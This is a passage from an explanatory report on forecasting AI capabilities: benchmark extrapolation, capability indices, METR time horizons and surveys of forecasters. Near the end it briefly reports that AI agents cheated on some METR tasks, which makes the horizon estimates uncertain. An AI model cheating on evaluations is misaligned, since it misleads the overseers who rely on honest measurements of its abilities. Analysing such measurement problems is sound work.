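The team then applied the method to three agent benchmarks and distinguished two levels of elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools and computing time to get a model's best performance. For low elicitation, they ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with one simple scaffold, which had a command line, Python and a file editor and stopped after 50 messages. For high elicitation, they added the best results from public leaderboards.

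At the start, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. That gap is 1.2 log-odds units, about as much as the frontier score rose in 2025.

The next table sets the forecasts beside the best scores at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI recorded them.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best score, end of 2025 |
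|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

Only the high-elicitation forecasts can be compared directly with the outcomes, because the best scores come from testers who tune their set-ups. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was six points too high, which is within the typical error of the backtest. The forecast for Cybench was 16 points too low, which is well outside that error.

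The SWE-bench Verified forecast depends on the assumption that 100% was attainable. The forecast rise from 62.2% to 87% in a year is an increase of 1.4 log-odds units. With a ceiling of 90%, the same increase would have ended at 81%, almost exactly the real score. Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems capped the score at 80%, because separate analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10% and because the models it has run have together solved 87% of the problems. But a ceiling of 90% would slow the curve well before scores reached 90%. Slower progress with no such ceiling would fit the outcome equally well.

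The two forecasts for Cybench were only 11 points apart, compared with 33 for SWE-bench Verified. Pimpale and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to how little effort had gone into eliciting good Cybench results by then. If they are right, their high-elicitation curve started too low, and part of the later rise came from better elicitation. The actual score is also slightly uncertain, with a standard error of about six points, because Anthropic ran only 39 tasks, of which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32.

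The RE-Bench forecast of 0.73 was 0.40 below the actual score of 1.13, but this comparison is the least fair of the three. The forecast used METR's scores for eight models, which METR had obtained without much elicitation, so the team offered no high-elicitation forecast. The 1.13 relied on many repeated attempts, as did the 0.61 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached before the forecast appeared. A forecast based on low-elicitation scores was bound to look low against such results.

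### Forecasting the date instead

The same curves also give dates. Pimpale and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew 10,000 random samples from the data points, refitted the curve to each one and looked at how much the results varied.

With high elicitation, they expected SWE-bench Verified to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. In February 2026 the leading models were still at about 81%. They expected Cybench to reach 90% in December 2026, with an interval from April 2026 to April 2029. They also expected RE-Bench to reach the human reference score of 1 in December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro passed that score 13 months early, which was still inside the interval. An interval of almost eight years is likely to contain the result even if the central estimate is poor, and it is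 little help to a developer deciding when to have safeguards ready.

All the intervals extend further after the forecast date than before it, partly because the waiting time is the distance to the target divided by the rate. In the invented example, the climb from 35% to 71% takes 12 months at 1.5 units a year, nine months at 2 units and 18 months at 1 unit. An error of 0.5 units a year therefore moves the date three months earlier or six months later.

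Bootstrapping shows how much the result depends on which models are in the data. It can't show whether the logistic curve or the ceiling is right, or whether the trend will continue. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they had few frontier models and made little effort at elicitation. Nearly all the models in their data had improved through larger training runs, but OpenAI's o1 had just shown that models could also improve by computing for longer before they answer. They warned that their forecasts might therefore be too conservative. The forecasts did turn out too conservative on Cybench and RE-Bench, but not on SWE-bench Verified.

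### How stable are curves fitted to compute?

A forecaster who knows how much compute a future model will use might still prefer to predict its scores from that compute. This only works if the relation between compute and scores stays stable as training methods improve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using thousands of models from 2022 to 2026. Most were open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further.

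They do not fit the curve to the very best score, since one odd result could shift it. For each level of compute they estimate the score that 98% of models stay below. With *z* as the logarithm of compute, their curve is

$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta z)$$

where *y*₀ is a floor, such as the score from guessing on a multiple-choice test, and *L* the height of the curve above the floor. Unlike Pimpale and colleagues, they estimate the ceiling (*y*₀ + *L*) from the data.

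For the main test, they divided the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard into four consecutive periods up to March 2025, fitted the curve to the models from one period and checked whether 98% of the models from the next fell below it. The share was within two percentage points of 98% on four of the six benchmarks, which mostly cover knowledge and general reasoning. Too many newer models scored above the curve on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, and to a lesser extent on a test of following instructions.

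The drift in mathematics was very large. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could reach about 3% on MATH Level 5 at the start of their data and 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, models of that size went from 15% to 52%. Because these comparisons hold model size fixed, most of the gain must come from better data and training methods. This may also be why release date predicted scores better than compute in two of the three rows of the earlier backtest, since a date reflects improvements in method as well as larger training runs.

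Zhang and colleagues checked the curve only at levels of compute that occurred in both periods, so they tested whether it stays valid over time, not whether it can forecast the scores of larger models. The logistic curve also came only slightly closer to the 98% target than a flat line that ignores compute, missing by an average of 2.2 percentage points rather than 3.6.

### Capability indices

Any single benchmark is useful for extrapolation only while its scores are moving through the middle of the curve, which may take a year or two. A capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one number per model. Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, built theirs on this equation:

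$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

*C*ₘ is the ability of model *m*, and *D*_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope *α*_b is large if the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because models then go from failing most of them to solving most of them over a small range of ability.

Ability and difficulty can't be observed directly, so a program estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. The missing scores don't matter as long as the tests overlap. If an old model and a new one have no benchmark in common, a third model can connect them if it shares some benchmarks with each. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty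 would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. The team therefore fixed WinoGrande, an older benchmark, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

Although the program received no dates, the ability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). GPT-5 is about 0.55 units above GPT-4.5. A straight line is much easier to extend than an S-curve because the forecaster doesn't need to know where the curve will flatten.

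To test the idea, Ho and colleagues extended the trend line from September 2024, just before the first reasoning models appeared, and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. A program that searched for a break in the trend placed one in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before and 0.69 after. Detecting such a break as it happens is harder. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it also detected a speedup in 38% of the simulations where there was none.

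### From an index value back to a score

The equation above converts an index forecast into a forecast for a particular benchmark. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.9 and a slope of 2.5, GPT-5, with an ability of 2.65, should score σ(2.5 × −0.25), or 35%. If the best model a year later is 0.55 units more able, it should score σ(2.5 × 0.30), or 68%. The log-odds of the score grow by the slope times the growth in ability, here 2.5 × 0.55, or about 1.4 units a year. Differences in slope therefore explain why some benchmarks saturate much faster than others while general ability grows at one steady pace.

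The conversion works better for some benchmarks than for others. Ho and colleagues accounted for 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, but they point out exceptions, including SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on it than its general ability would suggest, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower, perhaps because Anthropic concentrates more on code. The estimated difficulty of new benchmarks is probably too high, since most models tested so far have scored close to zero on them. If so, an index forecast would predict progress on a hard new benchmark later than it actually happens.

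Epoch AI publishes a version of this index with updated data, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, which makes 0.55 of the original units about 13 points. For each benchmark, Epoch AI also draws a logistic curve that shows the expected score at every index value. The index only uses scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out benchmarks that use Elo ratings, and an uncapped measure such as the normalised score on RE-Bench would need rescaling before it could be included.

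### A forecast of 169 for the end of 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, published her predictions for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the highest index score on 31 December was 169. She started from Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154, then the highest, and added a year's growth at the recent rate of 15.5 points per year.

She took an index value of 169 to imply a score of about 85% on the three original tiers of FrontierMath, but guessed that the real score would be nearer 80% because progress slows as a benchmark approaches saturation. The logistic curve already accounts for that slowdown, so a further reduction makes sense only if there is another reason for it, such as faulty problems that keep the maximum achievable score below 100%. For harder benchmarks that were far from saturated, she used the score the index implied.

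By September the forecast was on track. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release that month, scored 166 points. That was three points below the forecast, with almost four months left. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate that would add between four and five points in that time.

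The index has risen steadily enough for even a crude method to do well, with some luck. A line through the scores of o1-mini (September 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025) gives 162.4 for 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scores 162.5. But starting the line at o1, released only three months after o1-mini, would have given 159.6. These calculations use Epoch AI's current scores for the older models, which differ slightly from those available at the time.

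Such revisions matter for settling the forecast. Epoch AI estimates all the values together, so new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. It lists Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99 on one page and at 153.06 in its table of the frontier trend. The uncertainty around each value is larger than this difference. Claude Fable 5 has a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which is equivalent to almost six months of progress, so a final value of 166 or 172 would not show that Cotra was wrong about the trend.

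The method for calculating the index has also changed. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a new version that starts from assumptions about which values are plausible and updates them with the data, which gives a better basis for the uncertainty estimates. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on how perfect scores are treated. This is a general problem for logistic fits, because a score of 100% has infinite log-odds. Anyone who works with log-odds has to replace it with a slightly lower score, and choosing 99.9% instead of 99% raises the log-odds by 2.3. The value that settles Cotra's forecast may therefore be calculated differently from the 154 she started from.

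For research and engineering benchmarks, a domain-specific index may be a better starting point than the general index. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale. GPT-6 Astra has 170 points in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Someone forecasting a coding benchmark from the general index would therefore start from the wrong model.

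## Extrapolating the length of task that models can complete

Like a capability index, METR's time horizon gives forecasters a trend that outlasts any single benchmark. It measures a model's ability by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. In METR's original estimates, the 50% horizon is two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that no single benchmark is both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but both models fit on METR's chart.

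Task length, measured in hours, has no maximum that forecasters need to estimate. Since 2019, the logarithm of the length of task that the best models can complete has risen roughly linearly, so extrapolating the trend requires only a starting value and a slope.

### From timed people to a time horizon

METR first needs tasks of very different lengths. Its original suite had 170 tasks: 66 single steps that take a software developer one to 30 seconds, 97 HCAST tasks that take about a minute to 30 hours, and the seven RE-Bench tasks. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one of the longest tasks, which is to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies without processing any of them twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and human experts take 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

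METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeed, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. If nobody succeeds, METR estimates the length.

An AI agent then attempts each task several times, with no time limit and a generous limit on how much text it can read and write. The horizon therefore describes how much human work a task represents, not how long the agent takes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns that it also doesn't describe how long the agent can work unattended.

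To get a horizon from these results, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve is the same one that forecasters fit to benchmark scores, but it runs over the logarithm of task length instead of over calendar time:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h_{50} - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the human time for a task and *h*₅₀ the 50% horizon. If the two are equal, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by *β*. An 80% chance has log-odds of about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is

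$$h_{80} = h_{50} \times 2^{-1.39/\beta}$$

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's estimates for the model as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. These are 3.4 doublings apart, which makes *β* about 0.41, so the odds of success fall by a third each time the task length doubles. The curve predicts that the model will complete 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

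The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) acknowledges that this can lower a model's 80% horizon even though the model has become no worse at anything. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which implies more failures on short tasks. METR would prefer a more flexible curve but wanted a method that was easy to understand, and it had added the 80% figure mostly as a check.

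Other curves are also reasonable. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares METR's curve with one on which the chance of success decays exponentially with human time, as it would if the model ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. On that curve the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, so Opus 4.5's would be around an hour and a half instead of 27 minutes. On a set of mathematical programming problems, the models' ranking was almost identical under both curves and their horizons were of the same order of magnitude, so a forecaster can rely on the ranking more than on the 80% figure.

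### From horizons to a forecast

METR's second fit is a straight line through the logarithms of the frontier models' horizons, plotted against release date. The slope gives the doubling time *D*, and the forecast for a date *T* months ahead is

$$h(T) = h(0) \times 2^{T/D}$$

Small differences in *D* change the forecast a great deal. The table starts from the 4.8-hour time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and uses three doubling times that METR's data have supported at different times. The targets come from *The Customer Is the Builder*: a working week (40 hours), a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours).

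| Doubling time | Horizon after 12 months | Months to a 40-hour horizon | Months to 167 hours | Months to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours | 21 | 36 | 61 |
| 4 months | 39 hours | 12 | 20 | 35 |
| 89 days | 83 hours | 9 | 15 | 25 |

An error in the starting value affects the forecast less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon in November 2025 was half the estimate, every date in the table should be one doubling time later, whatever the target. An error in the doubling time shifts the dates more for longer targets. The top and bottom rows differ by one year for the 40-hour target and three years for the 2,000-hour target.

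Starting from a single model is still risky because the estimate for one model can be very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a range equal to 14 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Starting from the fitted line averages out some of this noise.

*The Customer Is the Builder* estimates uncertainty by bootstrapping over the models, as Pimpale and colleagues did, which leaves out uncertainty about the tasks. It also follows METR in excluding models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, because the suite can't measure them well. This rule is sensible, but it makes the trend look slightly slower than it is, because among models close to the limit, it keeps those with unluckily low measurements and drops those with high ones.

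### How the doubling time has changed

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated that the length of task models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They said progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but this was based on only six models.

METR (2026) improved the evidence in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 earlier models. It left out the others because they were no longer available, needed a different scaffold, or had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. Most of the new horizons were within the old confidence intervals. But the doubling time was now 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, compared with about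 196 days for the whole period since 2019.

In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, for example, fell from about 14.5 hours (with an interval of six to 98, as AIGazine reported) to about 12 hours (5.3 to 66). A regularisation penalty usually flattens the curve, and if a model completes most of the tasks, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The correction barely changes the doubling time, since even a 20% cut at the end of a two-year trend would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days by only about four days.

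METR introduced a new suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026 with a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, while models did worse on work that needs judgement. The new doubling time is reportedly about 3.6 months (110 days), between the two faster estimates from January. If that figure is right, the faster trend did not appear only because the older suite had too few long tasks.

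Other measures have also risen faster since 2024, although Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a similar doubling time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. The five-point rule comes from the same models that METR tested, so it doesn't independently confirm METR's trend, but it can be used to estimate horizons for models that METR hasn't measured.

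The doubling time also depends on what the models are allowed to do. *Think Fast* (2026) found a doubling time of 373 days for models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Its tasks covered a wider range of subjects than METR's, so the ban on written reasoning may explain only part of the difference between the two doubling times.

### Objections to the tasks and the human times

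In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin says he thinks we can learn almost nothing of substance from METR's chart. He considers many of the tasks contrived, and cites differences from real work that METR itself had listed: programs score the results, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake seldom ruins everything, and the environment changes only when the agent changes it. METR had also rated its tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

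Kwa and colleagues addressed this in their original paper. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves. A forecaster should therefore expect shorter horizons on messy work (Naam puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks inside OpenAI at about 16 minutes) but can't assume a longer doubling time. However, a program can score even METR's messiest tasks, so they're limited evidence about messier work.

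Witkin's next objection is that models may have seen the answers in training. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. He could identify 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks that METR used. Eleven of those had public solutions, and the tasks themselves were public in another ten. If newer models had memorised more answers than older ones, the trend would look steeper than it was. A rerun of the original analysis without the public HCAST tasks gave a doubling time of roughly eight months, which doesn't suggest that memorised answers created the trend. But the error bars were very large, and with only the private HCAST tasks, the 80% interval for when AI would reach a one-month horizon ran from early 2026 to mid-2047.

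Witkin is most critical of the human completion times. The HCAST team recruited 140 engineers, mainly through METR employees' professional contacts, and the engineers made 563 attempts. METR used 286 successful attempts for its 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task. It paid people $50 to $100 an hour, which Witkin suspects gave them a reason to work slowly.

The payment scheme also included bonuses that discouraged slow work. Anyone who completed a task earned a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time people spent on it. The fastest person earned a further bonus of their full hourly rate times that average. On a task that took four hours on average, working an hour longer than necessary earned one hour's pay but risked losing a bonus of four hours' pay. The incentives therefore don't clearly favour slow work. Even so, three people from one professional network are a poor basis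 for estimating how long a task takes software engineers in general.

How much such errors matter depends on whether they are the same for short and long tasks. Suppose everyone METR hired was twice as slow as a typical engineer. All the task lengths would be too long by a factor of two, and so would all the horizons. But on a logarithmic scale this moves the whole line up by one unit and leaves its slope alone:

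$$\log_2(2h) = 1 + \log_2 h$$

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this on METR's data. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move them up or down by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, since people who fail a task would probably have needed longer than those who succeed.

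The chart's slope could be biased. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to test this.

METR has also compared trends across different subjects, and many horizons have grown exponentially there too. In a reply on Transformer, Witkin objects that these comparisons share the same weaknesses, since annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are no more realistic, and AI companies train their models for all of these benchmarks. If he is right, the agreement between subjects is weaker evidence than the number of benchmarks suggests. But guessed times would still be unlikely to produce steady exponential growth in many subjects unless the models really were improving on those tasks.

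### Is every doubling the same size?

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, letting the data determine how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that can handle three-minute tasks is already close to handling half-hour ones. This contradicts a straight line on METR's chart, which implies that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes.

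This easy stretch doesn't explain the recent acceleration, because the acceleration came later. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists rounded horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, mostly on the easy stretch, and then about every three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6, where each doubling is harder. If Fithian is right, AI progress sped up even more after 2024 than METR's chart suggests.

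*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. Exponential growth in the horizon is therefore not evidence that underlying ability grows exponentially, though forecasters can still predict the horizon itself.

The past data also don't determine the shape of the curve. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four models to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. The models describe the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

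A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the horizon is 4.8 hours today. On one curve, it doubles every four months. On a second curve, the next doubling also takes four months, but each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first curve gives a horizon of 36 minutes a year ago and the second gives 51 minutes, a difference well within METR's error margins. A year from now, the first gives 38 hours and the second 50. After two years, the first gives 307 hours and the second about 2,000, which is a working year.

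### A forecast of 24 hours

Cotra's January 2026 predictions, which included the index value of 169, also covered time horizons. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the longest horizon reported so far was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Opus 4.5. Her median forecast for the longest horizon reported by the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to bound accurately, but probably about 40 hours.

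She started from the long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised her forecast because progress might recently have sped up. Over the 13 months from Opus 4.5's release to the end of 2026, her 15, 24 and 40 hours correspond to doubling times of about 8, 5.6 and 4.3 months. Two weeks later, METR published its estimate that the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, or 4.3 months, which matches her 80th percentile.

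Cotra's starting value was also already out of date. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December, and METR later estimated its horizon at about six hours. Opus 4.6 followed in February, with a horizon of about 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra withdrew the forecast as much too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

She relied more on the individual tasks than on the 12-hour figure, which she did not take literally. By her count on Planned Obsolescence, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours (a narrower count than the 31 in METR's announcement). Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With ten months left, she no longer found it plausible that AI agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours on the kind of software tasks METR uses, if anyone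 could measure it. That implies a doubling time of about three months, close to METR's 89 days.

Models reached the low end of her original range within months. In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more. The rest of the forecast is hard to grade because METR did not trust its measurements beyond 16 hours.

### Where the measurements break down

Lee explains that Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability. The interval for the length of task it can complete runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent rate. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

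The formula for the horizon explains much of the noise. With a slope like that of Opus 4.5, the predicted success rate falls from 60% to 50% when task length doubles. If luck changes a model's success rate on long tasks by ten percentage points, the 50% horizon can therefore change by about a factor of two. With 19 long tasks, a different result on two of them changes the success rate by about ten points. The shorter tasks make the full fit somewhat more stable, but they provide little information about where a very capable model starts to fail.

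Human times are also least certain for the longest tasks, because METR more often estimates them instead of measuring them. At the pay rates Witkin reports, timing three people on one 100-hour task would cost between $15,000 and $30,000, before bonuses and failed attempts. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated and concluded that it would have to design still longer tasks.

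Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that the suite has plenty of room left if one requires 80% or 95% success instead of 50%. A 50% success rate is too low for most practical uses, and Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only about four hours. But reaching 16 hours would take only two doublings, or eight months at a four-month doubling time. The 80% horizon also comes from the same two-parameter curve, so uncertainty about the long tasks affects it too.

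Cheating makes the results even harder to interpret. METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the agent had cheated. Counting those runs as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures, and neither choice is clearly right, since a cheated run doesn't show whether the agent could have done the work honestly. The gap between 11 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. On Cotra's original forecast, 11 hours would be below her 20th percentile and 71 hours above her 80th. A forecasting question about time horizons therefore has to specify how to treat cheating, as well as which task suite to use. It also needs a rule for missing results, because METR says on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it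 may skip some releases.

### When a long task is many short ones

Longer tasks would fix the measurement, but Cotra doubts that task length is still a meaningful measure for tasks that long. An hour spent debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A day's work on a simple browser game is a little easier to divide, though the parts still affect each other. People can usually split a month-long software project into pieces and work on them in parallel, and they nearly always do this with projects that take years of labour. Cotra thinks few tasks are inherently a year long in the way that fixing a bug is inherently an hour long. She compares large projects to an arithmetic test with 100 questions, which is really 100 separate tasks of 30 seconds each.

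In the extreme case, an AI system that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Some agents would plan and divide the work, others would carry out the pieces, and good records would mean that no single agent had to remember the whole project. The measured time horizon would rise sharply once it passed a certain length, and trend lines fitted to earlier models would not have predicted this.

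How far this works depends on whether the agents notice their failures. A 2,000-hour project can be divided into 25 pieces of 80 hours each. If failures are independent and every piece has to succeed on the first try, the project has an even chance only if the success rate per piece is about 97%. An agent with an 80-hour horizon at 50% would succeed on only half of the pieces. But if a test reliably shows when a piece has failed, the same agent can try again, and six attempts at each piece would be enough to reach that rate. This favours projects such as compilers, where tests can check most of the work. Cotra notes that agents have already done better on very precisely specified projects of this kind than their measured horizons would suggest.

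She doubts that the extreme case fully holds. People working on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it in ways that written tasks don't capture, and dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. The low scores on SWE-Marathon support her caution. As of June 2026, models evidently could not yet handle a long project as a series of short tasks.

A colleague of Cotra's at METR has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the hours one person would need. The two are nearly the same for tasks of up to about 20 hours but diverge for longer ones. If team time is the better measure of difficulty, steady progress in team time would appear as accelerating growth in METR's current measure. Forecasters would then need a new trend, based on team times that nobody has yet collected. In March, Cotra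 still put the probability that AI would take over all AI research within the year at 10%. But she wrote that, "for the first time", she saw no solid trend she could extrapolate to rule it out.

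## Collecting forecasts from people, and how those forecasts compared with the scores

People can consider information that a curve fitted to past scores doesn't include, such as a newly announced model or how hard companies are likely to train for a particular benchmark. The organisers of surveys, tournaments and forecasting sites collect people's forecasts and usually combine them by taking the median.

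Combining forecasts removes only part of the error. Suppose everyone makes the same error *B*, because they all overlooked the same thing, and each person also makes an error of their own with variance σ². If the personal errors are independent and average out to zero, the mean of *n* forecasts has an expected squared error of

$$B^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With several hundred respondents, individual errors nearly cancel out in the mean, and usually in the median too. The error that respondents share doesn't shrink as more people answer. So when the median of a large survey is far off, most respondents must have erred in the same direction.

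### Early contests and surveys

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised contests in which forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They expected the best models to score 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU in June 2022. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%.

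The much larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, partly to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of those 38 concerned AI benchmarks or competitions. For those four, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

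The largest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. The other three questions were about MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY. The same advance in language models led to all four misses, so they are not independent.

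The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. On average, neither group beat two very simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions suited these methods because they asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, but no evidence that it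 beat the trend method.

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues when machines would be able to do various things. Korzekwa and colleagues report that the respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI could fine-tune a language model by 2028. RE-Bench, released 13 months after the survey, already included a small task of this kind. The respondents also estimated that machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. In a survey a year earlier, the estimate was 2060.

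### Who answered the AI Digest survey

The AI Digest survey for 2025 is the most direct test of how well people can forecast research and engineering benchmarks, because it covered five benchmarks and the outcomes of all five questions are known. Binksmith and colleagues began it while people were publicly arguing about whether AI progress was stalling. They advertised it on X, in AI Digest's newsletter and through their own networks. After filtering, 421 respondents remained. All questions were optional, and between 345 and 380 people answered each benchmark question.

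The respondents were self-selected and not typical of AI researchers or the public. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

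For each benchmark, the organisers gave respondents a description of the tasks, the best AI scores so far, and human results where available. Respondents who read this had the main inputs for a simple extrapolation, except a longer history of scores.

### The five benchmark forecasts

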